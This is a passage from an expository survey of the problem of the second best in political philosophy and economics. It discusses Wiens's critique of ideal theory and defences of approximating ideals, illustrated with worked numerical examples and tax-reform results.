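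To make the argument valid again, a critic must replace premise 1 with the claim that at least one ideal principle will remain unmet in the actual world. Defenders of the Target View deny this claim, or at least see no reason to accept it in advance. Wiens allows that there may be good evidence for it in the case of a particular ideal, such as Rawls's, but knows of none for ideals in general. Getting that evidence might require people to try out a wide range of ideals and fail. Since merely suspecting that some principle will go unmet is not enough to apply the theorem, Wiens concludes that the theorem gives little reason to reject the Target View in general.

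Premise 2 may be true even though the theorem doesn't establish it, but Wiens asks for a separate argument. A simple example is enough, because the premise denies only a guarantee. In the three-good economy with value x·y·z, the ideal is to have equal amounts of all three goods if they cost the same. If x costs twice as much as the others, the best amounts are 0.5, 1 and 1, so x should no longer equal y and z. Goodin could therefore give up the theorem and still hold that principles worked out for one set of circumstances may not suit another. But the example doesn't support his suggestion that every prescription may need changing, because y and z should still be equal.

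The new first premise is also easier to defend over a short period. Because removable obstacles count too, the theorem applies for as long as a principle remains unmet, even if society will satisfy it one day. A government planning next year's budget, for example, may know that full equality of opportunity is decades away. The correction therefore protects ideals more as long-term goals than as guides to the next step.

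### What proponents of an ideal still have to show

The corrected theorem counts directly against the defence that getting as close as possible to the ideal is best even if society can never fully realize it. Anyone who gives this defence concedes that some principle will remain unmet, and when one principle is unmet, satisfying the others may not be best.

According to Wiens, people who propose an ideal as a target therefore have to do work that ideal theorists usually leave to others. They can try to show that society could fully reach the ideal. This requires a causal account of how the present situation came about, what keeps it in place, and whether any available intervention is likely enough to bring about the ideal. Describing a possible world in which the ideal comes about isn't enough. Wiens doesn't specify how likely success must be.

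If they cannot show this, they can try to show that trying to get close would lead to the best available outcome. They would have to estimate where the attempt would probably end, which may not be the point closest to the ideal, and compare this with the results of other policies. For instance, a campaign to abolish private schools might lead rich families to crowd into the districts with the best public schools. They would have to compare other policies with that result and the campaign's other possible results, taking into account their probabilities, rather than with the classless school system the campaigners had in mind.

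Wiens goes a little too far in writing that the theorem leaves people with "no reasonable expectation" that the best attainable state is the one closest to the ideal, since people often have good reason to expect things that aren't guaranteed. A reformer might know, for example, that earlier steps toward the same ideal nearly always helped. But that would itself be evidence about causes and alternatives, so the demand for such evidence is still reasonable.

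### Levels and ratios

Goodin and others who apply the theorem to politics usually think it affects only institutions and policies, not the underlying principles. In the 2019 paper, Wiens argues that it can affect principles as well. Some theorists arrive at principles by imagining different societies and asking which one achieves the best balance of more basic values, such as freedom, equality and security. This is a maximization problem in which F stands for the overall moral value of a society and G for the limits on how far it can realize all the values at once. The model does not fit theorists who defend a principle without weighing values in this way.

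Two kinds of principle can describe an ideal derived this way. A level principle specifies how much of one value to realize, as in "every citizen's basic needs should be satisfied." A ratio principle specifies how to balance two values, for instance by giving basic needs priority over equal political rights. Lipsey and Lancaster's optimum conditions correspond to ratio principles, so Wiens infers that their warning applies when something prevents a society from satisfying a ratio principle. Limits on the level of one value, or changes in how hard the values are to realize, also move a society away from the ideal, but only in ways people would expect.

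We can test this with the three-good example. Let x, y and z be amounts of schooling, hospital care and policing, with value x·y·z and a total budget of 3. The ideal level of each is 1, and the ideal ratio principles are that x equals z and y equals z. Three obstacles might prevent us from reaching this ideal.

Suppose a law caps schooling at 0.5. The remaining 2.5 is best split evenly, with 1.25 each for hospitals and police. Suppose instead that schooling becomes twice as expensive, so the budget is 2x + y + z = 3. It is then best to spend a third of the money on each service, which buys 0.5 of schooling and 1 each of hospital care and policing. Finally, suppose a coalition partner will vote only for budgets with exactly twice as much policing as schooling, which is the familiar obstacle z = 2x.

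| Obstacle | Schooling (x) | Hospitals (y) | Policing (z) | Value | Is y = z still best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Schooling capped at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.781 | Yes |
| Schooling costs double | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Policing must be twice schooling | 0.667 | 1 | 1.333 | 0.889 | No |

Only the coalition partner's demand upsets the balance between hospitals and police, even though the demand has nothing to do with hospitals. Under the cap, moving money between hospitals and police has no effect on schooling. But the coalition deal requires any increase in policing to come with an increase in schooling, which is in short supply, so it is worth taking some money from hospitals to pay for both. In the proof's notation, the correction terms for y and z are zero under the cap, but the term for z is not zero under the deal.

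The cap and the higher price do more damage here than the deal, but more of the ideal's guidance still applies under them. How much an obstacle harms a society doesn't determine how far it changes what the society should do about everything else.

The size of a shortage also does not show whether the ideal balance still applies. If the law capped schooling at two thirds instead of a half, schooling would be exactly as scarce as under the coalition deal. But hospitals and police should be equal under the cap, at about 1.17 each, and unequal under the deal. To know whether the balance applies, a reformer has to find out how the shortage would respond to changes in other policies.

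Schooling and policing are out of balance under the cap as well, so an optimum condition is unmet. The 2015 paper treats any unmet optimum condition as enough to trigger the theorem. This isn't wrong, since "not necessarily best" allows for cases in which keeping the other conditions is best, but it doesn't distinguish between obstacles with very different effects. In a footnote to the later paper, Wiens admits that the earlier one was "not precise enough" about these differences.

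### A rule and a fixed proportion

The claim that a cap leaves the other ratios alone needs care, because a ratio principle here is an equation, and the proportion it recommends may vary. In the schooling example the equation is y = z, but it can be more complicated when one good partly replaces another.

Suppose that x is trains, y is buses, z is housing, and overall value is z(√x + √y)², again with a total of 3. The best amounts are 0.75 of trains, 0.75 of buses and 1.5 of housing, which is twice as much housing as buses. If trains become unavailable, the best plan is 1.5 each of buses and housing, for a value of 2.25. A planner who still insisted on twice as much housing as buses would provide 2 of housing and 1 of buses, for a value of 2.

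The equation that balances buses against housing, z = y + √(xy), holds with or without trains, but the proportion it recommends changes with x. This fits the claim that a cap leads only to expected adjustments, since anyone would expect a city without trains to need more buses. But someone who remembers the ideal as a fixed proportion, such as two parts housing to one part buses, will go wrong even though nothing has blocked a ratio. And when an ideal has many parts that partly replace each other, it may be hard to know what adjustments to expect.

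### A model of freedom, equality and security

Wiens illustrates the effect of a blocked ratio with a model of freedom (f), equality (e) and security (s), each measured from 0 to 1. The overall value of a society is e·f·s. The limits on what it can achieve are f + e²s² = 1, so more freedom comes at the expense of equality, security or both. In the ideal society that Wiens reports, f is about 0.67 and e and s are each about 0.76. The ideal ratio principles are:

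f/s = 2se²

f/e = 2es²

The obstacle doubles the right-hand side of the principle for freedom and security, so that f/s = 4se². Wiens writes that nothing prevents the society from satisfying the other principle, for freedom and equality, and then shows that the best attainable society doesn't satisfy it.

However, the two principles are the same equation. Multiplying the first by s or the second by e gives f = 2e²s². The obstacle requires f = 4e²s², so no society within the limits could keep either principle. The obstacle and the limits together fix f at 0.8 and the product of e and s at about 0.45. Every society that meets them has the same value, about 0.358, compared with 0.385 for the ideal. The model therefore does not show a society doing better by departing from a principle that it could have kept.

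Equality and security appear only as the product es, both in the value function and in the limits, so the model effectively has two variables. But the theorem requires at least three, because one condition has to fail while another remains attainable.

The same feature undermines the model's example of a cap. Wiens limits equality to 0.6 and finds that security should rise to 0.96 while freedom stays the same. But this leaves the product of equality and security at its ideal value, so the society is exactly as good as before. The model has many equally good ideal societies, and the capped one is another of them. Both ratio principles still hold as equations, although Wiens reports that the one for freedom and equality does not. The plain proportions both change, with freedom divided by security falling from 0.88 to 0.69 and freedom divided by equality rising from 0.88 to 1.11.

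Giving equality and security separate costs fixes the model. Let the limits be f + e² + s² = 1 and keep the same value function. The ideal is then 0.5 of each, and the ratio principles are f = 2e² and f = 2s², which are independent. Suppose an obstacle forces f to equal 4s². A society could still keep f = 2e², for a value of 0.1154. The best attainable society has f = 0.6, e = 0.5 and s of about 0.39, for a value of 0.1162. Here f is 2.4 times e², so the society does better by departing from a principle it could have kept, though by less than 1 percent.

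The flaw in the published model does not affect the theorem, which Lipsey and Lancaster proved for functions in general. It also does not affect the extension to moral principles, which requires only that a theorist's reasoning have the form of a maximization problem with at least three interacting values.

### Whether reformers need the ideal at all

If reformers make the comparisons that the 2015 paper requires and find out which attainable society is best, they already know what to aim for. Learning that this society is also the closest to the ideal gives them no further reason to pursue it, which is awkward for ideal theory. Wiens (2014), in *Against Ideal Guidance*, develops this thought into a separate argument that does not depend on Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem.

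Wiens concludes that Rawls's ideal is redundant as a target for reform. Rawls's principles are supposed to describe the best society under Rawls's assumptions, but reformers need principles that describe the best society they could actually bring about. If the assumptions match the real limits on what is feasible, Rawls's principles are the right target, but reformers can know this only by studying those limits and working out which society within them is best. That study would give them the target without Rawls. If the assumptions don't match, the feasible society closest to Rawls's ideal could still be the best one, but reformers could know this only by identifying the best feasible society first.

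Wiens's argument goes further than Sen's point that people can compare two societies without describing a perfect one. Defenders of ideal theory had replied to Sen that an ideal can be useful without being necessary, as a guidebook is for a traveller. Wiens argues that an ideal provides no useful information about what to aim for, even to people who already have one.

Ideals might instead serve as a benchmark for ranking the available options. Wiens objects with an example about the difference principle. In one society the worst off receive 100 and the richest 13,000, while in another the figures are 90 and 4,500. Both societies offer the same liberties and opportunities, and in both the rich can easily move their money abroad while most workers cannot leave. Only the more unequal society has given in to threats from the rich. The difference principle favours that society, because the worst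 off have more there. Wiens thinks the other society better respects the equality of citizens, one of the values behind the principle. Someone who cares mainly about how much the poor have could reasonably disagree, so this objection is less secure than the redundancy argument.

In 2022 the philosophers Eva Erman and Niklas Möller published a detailed critique. Wiens (2022), in *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*, accepts that their criticisms are "largely correct" and describes the original model as obscure and clumsy in places. One of their objections was that reformers can't skip political theory, because nobody can tell which feasible society is best without a theory to judge by.

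The revised argument avoids this problem by distinguishing a theory of justice from the standard used to choose between such theories. If Rawls's principles were both, the case for them would be circular, because the principles would be used to justify themselves. The standard has to be more basic, such as a view about the relative importance of liberty and material well-being. Reformers need a standard of this kind, but Wiens argues that they can apply it directly to the feasible options, without first using it to derive principles for an idealized society.

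Erman and Möller also suggested that ideal theory is meant to identify the upper limit of what a society can achieve, in which case the ideal would be the best feasible society by definition. Wiens replies that theorists cannot just stipulate this. Rawls's favourable circumstances are better than the present ones, but other feasible circumstances may be better still, and only a comparison would show whether any are.

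The revised conclusion is more modest than the original. It concerns the principles a society should end up satisfying, and leaves open which principles people should try to satisfy. Given human psychology, people might get closer to the best feasible society by aiming at an impossible one, though Wiens thinks anyone who believes this has to argue for it. Constructing an ideal may also help theorists clarify concepts such as liberty.

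Even in this form, the redundancy argument works best against someone who could survey every feasible society, which nobody can do. Wiens responds that if nobody can identify the best feasible society, nobody can establish that the ideal is the right target either, which counts against the Target View. But people often rely on indirect signs that they cannot check in each case. A doctor may treat a high fever as a sign of infection before test results come back, because the two have often gone together in past patients. Similarly, resemblance to an ideal would be informative if societies that came to resemble it had usually become better. The redundancy argument leaves open the empirical question of whether they have.

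*The Best and the Rest* (Wiens 2024), a draft of a book published in 2025, makes a different sceptical case, about imagined societies rather than the principles that theorists draw from them. Its central claim is that the reasoning theorists use to single out one imagined society as ideal tends to support a rival with conflicting features equally well. So the fact that a principle describes an ideal society is no reason to prefer it, although there may be other reasons, such as the injustices that adopting it would remedy. Wiens presents this as a conjecture that theorists have the burden of refuting, and proposes using imagined societies to make abstract ideas definite instead. For example, Rousseau's assembly of citizens, who set aside their private interests when they vote, illustrates how people whose interests conflict could still share a conception of the common good.

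In a forthcoming article with K. Hankins and R. Muldoon, Wiens returns to the practical question of whether efforts at social change should aim at a long-term ideal. Moving toward an ideal may require short-term sacrifices, while steady small improvements may make the ideal harder to reach. The three authors think that philosophers' usual methods are too speculative to determine how large these drawbacks are, and propose a framework of structured thought experiments to investigate them.

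## The case for approximation as a default

Defenders of approximation accept that the option closest to an ideal is not always the best one available. Some argue that approximation fails because reformers describe the ideal badly, and that with a better description they could safely aim for the closest option. Others argue that even if approximation sometimes fails, it can be a good default, meaning a course of action that reformers consider first and follow unless they have good evidence against it.

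### Surface features and underlying values

Räikkä (2000), in *The Problem of the Second Best*, examines how the theorem is "description-sensitive." Suppose a reformer thinks the most effective way to achieve social justice is to protect civil liberties and build a welfare safety net. Räikkä points out that, for this reformer, being asked to do those two things is the same as being asked to promote social justice in the most effective way. But if the country can't afford a safety net, the two requests require different things. Under the first, the reformer should still protect civil liberties as planned, while under the second, the reformer should do whatever now achieves the most justice.

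In a footnote to *Political Ideals and Political Practice*, Goodin concedes much of this. He says that second-best problems arise particularly when people describe an ideal by its "surface attributes" rather than by the underlying sources of its value. One of his examples is the wish for a liberal democracy with a market economy, a welfare safety net and open borders. If people want these things because they make citizens free and secure, and one is unavailable, they can ask what else would do so.

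Goodin limits the concession in two ways. People usually state their political ideals in surface terms, so the problem remains common. The problem also applies to the underlying values if they interact. Wiens later supported this second point by extending the theorem to abstract principles.

Adam Swift and Pablo Gilabert, who both defend ideal theory against Sen, also look to the values behind an ideal. Swift argues that philosophers can work out which values matter and how much, social scientists can work out what is feasible, and together they can rank options far from the ideal. Gilabert thinks a theory of justice can also show people which features of institutions to compare. These are good reasons to study justice, but they do not support approximation, because a reformer who can rank the options by the values themselves does not need to ask which option most resembles the ideal.

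In a review of Räikkä's later book *Social Justice in Practice*, Lawford-Smith (2016) goes further and denies that values depend on each other. The book gives the example of a traveller who can't reach a holiday destination and gets as near as possible, which might mean ending up in the ocean. Lawford-Smith replies that distance on a map is the wrong measure. If the traveller wanted sunshine and rest, the best approximation might be on another continent. Similarly, people who want Scottish independence for the sake of community, security and self-determination might get the most of all three from an arrangement that looks little like independence.

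But Lawford-Smith asserts that values are independent without arguing for it, and the Scottish example leaves room for doubt. Self-determination may be worth much less to a country that can't defend its decisions against a stronger neighbour.

### Closeness in basic goods

Schwarz makes the argument more exact by measuring closeness in basic goods, which are things that are valuable in themselves and not only for what they lead to. Schwarz assumes that basic goods are separable, so that total value is a sum in which each term depends on the amount of a single good:

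V(X₁, …, Xₙ) = V₁(X₁) + … + Vₙ(Xₙ)

Separability alone does not justify getting as close to the ideal as possible. Suppose the ideal amount of one good is 7, but amounts of 6 or more are out of reach. The best amount below 6 might be 2, and a reformer should then choose 2 rather than 5.9. Schwarz therefore adds the assumption that more of a basic good is always better, and concludes that the best achievable state is plausibly the one closest to the ideal.

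Suppose a city wants to build a 7-kilometre tram line from the centre to the airport, but a marsh turns out to block the route just before the sixth kilometre. The first 2 kilometres run through busy streets and the rest through fields, so a line that stops at the marsh would carry only a few more people than one that stops at the edge of town. Each kilometre costs 10, the budget is 70, and the city can spend anything left over on equally worthwhile things.

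| Line | Value of journeys | Money left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 km (the ideal) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 5.5 km | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| 2 km | 25 | 50 | 75 |

Measured in kilometres of track, the 5.5-kilometre line is closer to the ideal, but the 2-kilometre line is better. Schwarz would say that track is not a basic good. Journeys and the other things the city could buy are nearer to what people care about, and more of either is always better.

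The 5.5-kilometre line is still closer to the ideal when we measure closeness in these two goods. Its journeys are worth 30, which is nearer to the ideal's 100 than the shorter line's 25 is, and it saves 15, which is nearer to the ideal's 0 than the shorter line's 50 is. The shorter line is better because it saves much more money than the ideal would, but ordinary distance counts that surplus as a departure from the ideal.

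Schwarz avoids this result by treating the ideal as a state in which every basic good is at its maximum. Here that would mean having all the journeys and keeping all the money, for a total of 170. The 2-kilometre line falls 95 short of this and the 5.5-kilometre line falls 125 short, so the better line is now also the closer one. But many political ideals don't maximise every good. Rawls's principles, for instance, are meant to balance competing values, and a society could easily have more of one value than the ideal balance contains.

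Even when the ideal has the maximum amount of every good, an option's total shortfall in value is the ideal's value minus the option's value. The option with the smallest shortfall is therefore the best option, and anyone who can calculate an option's shortfall can also calculate its value. If reformers measure the shortfall in amounts of each good rather than in value, the closest option may not be the best, because a small loss of an important good may matter more than a large loss of a minor one.

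One part of Schwarz's argument can guide choices without such calculations. If more of each good is always better, then an option with at least as much of every good as another, and more of at least one, is the better option. We don't need to know how important each good is, and the goods don't have to be separable. But we can't use this rule to choose between the two tram lines, or between the options in most hard political choices, because each option has more of some good than the other.

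The same example shows that Goodin concedes too much in *The Bioethics of Second Best*. He writes that if only one criterion matters, the second-best option must be the one closest to the ideal on that criterion. This is true of something like journeys, of which more is always better, but not of the length of a tram line or the share of red wine in a glass.

It is also unclear whether basic goods are separable. Pleasure is a plausible basic good, but many people think that a torturer's pleasure makes the situation worse. Defenders could reply that the basic good is really innocent pleasure. Goodin describes a general version of this move in *Political Ideals and Political Practice*. Many models of decision-making assume, as Schwarz does, that goals are independent and that more is always better. The decision theorist Ralph Keeney suggests that when two goals seem to depend on each other,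 the analyst has probably left out a further goal. If liberty and equality are worth more together, for example, the analyst can include their combination as a third goal and still sum the values.

Counting combinations of values as additional values can make nearly any set of values look separable. But to say how much the combination of liberty and equality is worth, the analyst must already know how the two interact. Räikkä allows that such models have mathematical advantages, but suggests that we may have to reject them because they are misleading.

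### How strong a warning the critics need

Oba (2024), in *Is Approximation of an Ideal Defensible?*, takes a different approach and defends approximation of institutions and policies, the surface features that Goodin thought most likely to cause trouble. Oba doesn't claim that the closest option is always best and begins by asking how strong the critics' warning is. It could be any of the following:

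- Very strong: approximation never brings about the best available outcome.
- Strong: approximation is likely to fail to bring it about.
- Moderate: approximation occasionally fails to bring it about.
- Weak: approximation does not necessarily bring it about.

Oba thinks critics mostly defend the weak warning but write as if they had established the moderate one. The weak warning is only that failure is possible, which is easy to defend. Oba compares it to the possibility of an alien invasion, which nobody can rule out but which has no place in ordinary policymaking.

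The comparison to an alien invasion is unfair to the critics, because nobody has ever seen one, while economists have known for decades that one tax can change the effects of another. A known kind of failure deserves some attention even if nobody knows how common it is. Still, Oba is right that a reformer can't work out from the weak warning how much attention to give that failure.

Oba argues that critics must show that failures are both common and hard to avoid to establish the moderate warning, and that their examples show neither. A car buyer who knows that luxury matters most can give it the most weight, and anyone who knows a little about wine will not mix red with white. Where policies on education, health and employment affect one another, governments can treat them as a single unit.

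Oba also considers a more political example from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. Under Ronald Dworkin's theory of equality, people are responsible for their choices, but only against a background of fair shares. Wolff warns that governments would adopt the part about responsibility, which is easier, and neglect the background, so an attempt to approximate Dworkin's ideal would end in something like Thatcherism. Oba replies that this would be a "silly mistake," because for Dworkin responsibility matters only as an expression of equal concern for everyone. But a government might make the mistake on purpose because the easier part also costs less, and a better understanding of Dworkin would not prevent that.

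Critics can also reply that their examples are easy to handle only because the examples state which things interact. The patient in Estlund's story, for instance, is told that the pills interact. In practice, a reformer can't group together policies whose interaction nobody has noticed, so approximation may look safe when it isn't.

Grouping policies has limits even when the interactions are known. In *The Bioethics of Second Best*, Goodin borrows Herbert Simon's idea of a "nearly decomposable" system, whose parts interact a great deal within groups but hardly at all between them. Oba's method works only if society is like this. If it isn't, the groups have to keep growing, and Goodin thinks problems that interact across the whole world would require a world government. Grouping on a smaller scale can be difficult too. In the 1990s the Canadian province of Prince Edward Island made regional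 authorities responsible for a wide range of health and community services, so that they could move money to wherever it did the most good. According to Goodin, this had little success.

Oba's demand for evidence also applies to Oba's own position, since nobody can know that approximation is reliable without knowing how often it fails. Oba accepts that the critics' failure to prove their case shows only that "the jury is still out," and so offers a separate argument for approximation.

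### Sophisticated approximation

Oba calls the proposed strategy "sophisticated approximation." Reformers choose which features of the ideal to copy and which policies to treat as a unit. They make institutions more like the ideal in those respects one step at a time, using what they learn at each step to improve the next. Oba judges the strategy by its results over many reforms, so an occasional setback doesn't mean the strategy has failed. If a step looks likely to go badly, reformers can do something else and return to approximation later. Oba treats Estlund's countervailing deviations as temporary tactics of this kind.

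The simplest improvement on crude approximation is to compare patterns as well as single features. An object with three yellow parts and an object with three blue parts share no colour, but each is the same colour all over. Similarly, Oba suggests that someone choosing a wine should consider the balance of tannin, acidity and sweetness, not just check that each is present.

This advice is sensible for wine, but it can be bad in the cases the theorem covers, because Lipsey and Lancaster's conditions are themselves about patterns. In the three-good example, a planner who set y equal to z, to preserve what was left of the ideal's pattern, did worse than one who ignored the pattern and kept y at its ideal amount.

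A more demanding improvement is to look for features in which societies closer to the ideal also tend to be better. Oba imagines that Americans come to see German co-determination, under which workers elect some of a company's directors, as the ideal economic system. They can't copy it completely, but the correlation between closeness to it and desirability is about 0.7. Any one reform might make things worse, but Oba thinks Americans could reasonably expect a long series of reforms to make things much better.

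The figure of 0.7 is only an illustration, and Oba admits that such correlations are extremely hard to estimate. But common sense can rule out some features. The bargaining power of German workers probably affects how well the system works, while German punctuality probably doesn't. Beyond common sense, Oba recommends using what the philosopher Tom Schoonen calls explicit structural knowledge, general knowledge of how certain features help cause a desirable result.

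Oba adds that the correlations don't need to be high and "just have to beat coin-tossing." This is too optimistic. If six reforms each improve a society by 1 and four each set it back by 2, most of the reforms have succeeded but the society is worse off. The range of options the correlation covers also matters. Suppose a drinker rates glasses containing 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent red wine at 6, 3, 2, 5 and 10. The correlation between the share of red and the rating is about 0.5. But if pure red is unavailable, the correlation among the remaining four glasses is about −0.3, and plain white is the best of them. A correlation that includes the ideal can therefore mislead people who will never reach it.

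Oba expects the correlation to improve as reform goes on, because similar institutions tend to reinforce each other. This may well be true, but such reinforcement is a form of interaction, and it implies that the first few institutions introduced into an unreformed society would work worst, because they would have few others of the same kind alongside them. A reform programme that stalls early may leave the society with only those.

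### Getting nearer for the sake of later

Closeness can also make the ideal easier to reach. Oba imagines someone who ranks a universal basic income first, the German welfare state second and an American-style negative income tax third. A negative income tax is structured more like a basic income than the German system is, so a country might move from it to a basic income more easily. Replacing the German system with a negative income tax would then make the country worse for now but make the ideal easier to reach. People who live under part of an ideal may also learn more about how the rest would work.

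These benefits can be real, but whether they justify a loss depends on the numbers. Suppose the figures for the tram lines are yearly, and that building 5.5 kilometres now would guarantee a route across the marsh in ten years, while a 2-kilometre line would never be extended. With the longer line, the city would lose 30 a year for ten years. It would then gain 25 a year, so it would take another twelve years to break even. If the route across the marsh were only a possibility, the case for the longer line would be weaker still. Oba's account leaves room for such calculations, but the longer line's closeness to the ideal is not a substitute for them.

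Oba recognizes that closeness does not always help. A mixture of red and white wine looks much more like red wine than red grapes do, but it is easier to make red wine from the grapes. Oba answers that grapes may be closer to red wine in their material composition, so the correlation could still hold under a suitable description. But we know that this description is suitable only because we already know that people can make wine from grapes. If reformers may change the description whenever closeness gives the wrong answer, they can always make it fit what they already know, but they cannot learn anything new from it.

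In *The Bioethics of Second Best*, Goodin had already proposed a "robustness" strategy for planning ahead when what is feasible may change faster than governments can change their policies. Suppose the third- and fourth-best policies are available now. If the fourth-best would make it easier to switch to the second-best when that becomes possible, a government might do better to choose the fourth-best. Goodin thinks that ease of switching should always count for something, but that other reasons can outweigh it, for example when the fourth-best policy is much worse or the change is unlikely to come.

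Oba argues that this is approximation over a longer period, because the government accepts a worse policy now to get nearer to the ideal later. This account fits the example of the third- and fourth-best policies only if the second-best policy resembles the ideal, which Goodin doesn't assume. It doesn't fit Goodin's vaccination example, in which a government protects a few communities thoroughly in case travel between them increases. That government is preparing for worse circumstances without bringing universal protection any closer, so robustness is at least partly a separate strategy.

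### Judging each case separately

The main rival to approximation is to compare the available options afresh each time and choose the best, which Oba calls "case-by-case empiricism" and attributes to Sen, Goodin and Wiens. Oba sees three disadvantages. Policy might become erratic, with a government introducing a basic income one year and abolishing it the next. Society might get stuck at a point where every small change makes things worse, although a much better arrangement lies further away. And evaluating every option without any presumption takes a lot of work, while existing injustices continue.

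*Incomplete Ideal Theory* (Berg 2019) develops the worry about getting stuck. One proposal for slowing climate change is to scatter iron filings in the ocean to feed plankton that absorb carbon dioxide. Adding the iron might be the best way to reach the society we want, even though we would prefer a society without iron in its oceans to an otherwise similar one with it. Berg concludes that the problem of the second best also affects people who compare societies with no long-term goal in mind, and that it affects ideal theorists only when they ignore how the parts of their ideal interact.

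Critics of approximation can accept most of this. Someone who judges each case separately can still consider how hard a policy would be to reverse or what effects it would have in fifty years. Berg's example also supports looking ahead more than it supports resembling the ideal, since an ideal society would presumably not have iron filings in its oceans. And Berg allows that a limited goal, such as reducing some of the harm from climate change, can guide progress for a while, although a society might get stuck once it reaches that goal.

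The political philosopher Gerald Gaus argues that societies often have to choose between fairly certain improvements nearby and a distant, uncertain ideal. Räikkä (2017), in *Gaus on Ideal Justice*, replies that they can often pursue both. A school principal, for instance, can look for ways to end bullying while deciding how to handle the bullying that will happen in the meantime. In Räikkä's example, the principal sets up a committee for each task, but there is too little money for both, and neither achieves its goal. Räikkä thinks such problems usually have a fairly easy solution. But the principal still has to decide how to divide the money, and knowing that an ideal school has no bullying doesn't settle that.

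Oba's argument that approximation saves work is more persuasive, because no government can study every option. But it conflicts with another part of Oba's defence. One objection to sophisticated approximation is that it is too demanding, because policymakers would have to understand both Dworkin's philosophy and the relevant social science. Oba replies that all serious policymaking requires careful moral judgment and empirical study. If so, approximation saves less work than it first seemed to. Its remaining advantage is that policymakers can use it to decide which option to study first.

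### Whether the right description gives away the answer

Each of these defences relies on choosing the right description of the ideal. Lawford-Smith's traveller has to know that sunshine matters more than location, Schwarz's reformer has to know which goods are basic, and Oba's reformers have to know which features go with desirability. Wiens had argued that proponents of an ideal must study causes and compare alternatives. Approximation can't replace that work if choosing a description requires it.

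Hammerton and Patra accept that approximation is redundant for anyone who already knows how the features of each option determine its value. A dealer who buys plain gold by weight can simply weigh each piece, without asking which one most resembles the most valuable. But people are seldom in this position. Someone comparing the prices of paintings by Van Gogh and Vermeer may know that the artist, size and period all matter without knowing exactly how they combine. Hammerton and Patra think approximation is a useful rule of thumb in such cases. Its strength depends on the probability, which they call α, that a ranking by relevant similarity matches the ranking by value. If ordinary gold jewellery is ranked by weight, α would be fairly high, although fine workmanship can make a light piece expensive. For a collection that includes an antique coin and a bangle once worn by Princess Diana, α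 would be very low.

So choosing a description requires some knowledge of what makes options better or worse, but this can be general knowledge from other cases. The redundancy objection therefore limits what approximation can do, but doesn't defeat it as a default. Under Hammerton and Patra's method, one option is closer to the ideal than another only if it has at least as much of every relevant feature. The method can't rank a country that allows protest but holds no elections against one that holds elections but bans protest, if the press is equally free in both. Ranking them would require knowing how much each feature matters.

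The method also assumes that each relevant feature improves an option by itself, so reformers need to know that the features don't interact in ways that reverse their effects. Such interactions are the hardest thing to learn about from other cases. A dealer can study thousands of past sales to learn how size and period affect a painting's price. Nobody has a comparable record of societies that moved part of the way toward Rawls's ideal or Dworkin's. Reformers mostly have evidence about single policies, each tried in a particular setting, and a policy that worked well there may work differently when combined with others.

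## How strongly the parts of an ideal interact, and how often approximation fails

Whether approximation is a good default depends on how much the value of one part of an ideal depends on the other parts. Neither side has established how strong this dependence is for any political ideal. Economists have come closer, because they can write down how goods affect one another and sometimes estimate those effects from data. They have proved that some of the ideal's rules still hold when others fail, and have also found cases where following the ideal's rule does harm.

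### Efficient production despite distorting taxes

In an economist's ideal world, governments raise money through lump-sum taxes, which are fixed amounts that people owe whatever they do. These taxes don't discourage anyone from working or buying. But to share the burden fairly, a government would need private information, such as how much each person is able to earn. Real governments therefore tax work and spending, which makes the prices consumers pay differ from the prices producers receive, so many of the conditions for efficiency fail.

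In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that one important group of the remaining conditions still applies, although Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem might suggest otherwise. *Reassessing the Diamond/Mirrlees Efficiency Theorem* (Hammond 2000) explains that the best outcome a government can reach with distorting taxes still requires efficient production, meaning that no reshuffling of work among producers could yield more of one good without yielding less of another.

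Suppose one farm can grow two more tonnes of barley by growing one tonne less wheat, while a second can grow one more tonne of wheat by growing one tonne less barley. If both do this, the country has as much wheat as before and an extra tonne of barley. The government can get the farms to switch by changing the prices they receive, and adjust its taxes so that shop prices stay the same. It can then pass on the extra barley by cutting the tax on barley slightly. Everyone who buys barley gains and nobody loses, so the original arrangement was not the best attainable.

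Each step of this argument relies on a condition. The government must be able to tax or subsidize every good separately, or it could not shield shoppers from the change in farm prices. A small tax cut must change what people buy only slightly, so that the extra barley can meet the new demand. The farms' owners must not lose more in profits from the switch than they gain as shoppers, so the proof needs special rules for profits. Diamond and Mirrlees also assumed that each tax is a constant amount per unit. Hammond shows that the result holds more widely, for instance when some goods come only in whole units, as long as the government can pass on the gains by enlarging everyone's budget.

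Mirrlees and Ian Little put the result to practical use by advising small countries to value a public project's traded inputs and outputs at world prices, even where taxes distort domestic prices.

In Lipsey and Lancaster's own example, by contrast, a nationalized industry should abandon the ideal rule of pricing at marginal cost and charge more. Their government cannot change a monopolist's markup, whereas Diamond and Mirrlees's government lacks lump-sum taxes but controls every other tax. How much of an ideal is still worth following when one part fails therefore depends partly on what tools remain to offset the damage.

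### Shrinking every distortion together

Under certain conditions, cutting all distortions by the same proportion makes people better off even when the reform falls short of the best attainable outcome, whereas removing a single distortion might make them worse off. Edward Foster and Hugo Sonnenschein published the classic version of this result in 1970, and Tatsuo Hatta developed it in 1977.

The three-good economy with value x·y·z illustrates the difference. Each good costs 1 to produce. The government taxes x at 100 percent and y at 50 percent, leaves z untaxed, and returns the revenue to consumers. With this value function, people spend the same amount on each good.

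| Policy | x | y | z | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original taxes | 0.692 | 0.923 | 1.385 | 0.885 |
| Repeal only the tax on y | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.864 |
| Halve both taxes | 0.811 | 0.973 | 1.216 | 0.959 |
| Repeal both taxes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Repealing the tax on y satisfies one more of the ideal's conditions, but it draws spending away from x, which people already buy too little of. Halving both taxes avoids this problem because x gets cheaper too.

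Proportional tax cuts work in general because they free up resources. If the government cuts every tax by 1 percent and adjusts incomes so that everyone stays exactly as well off as before, people buy more of the heavily taxed goods, which they value most relative to what those goods cost to produce. Keeping people at the same standard of living then takes fewer resources, and the government can use the resources saved to raise that standard.

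In its simplest form, the argument assumes constant production costs and either a single consumer or a government that handles distribution. It also assumes that there are no "inferior" goods, which people buy less of as they get richer. Most importantly, it requires every distortion to shrink. If one cannot, as in Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem, improvement is no longer guaranteed. Lipsey also asks how anyone could measure an equal reduction in things as different as monopoly power, pollution and missing information.

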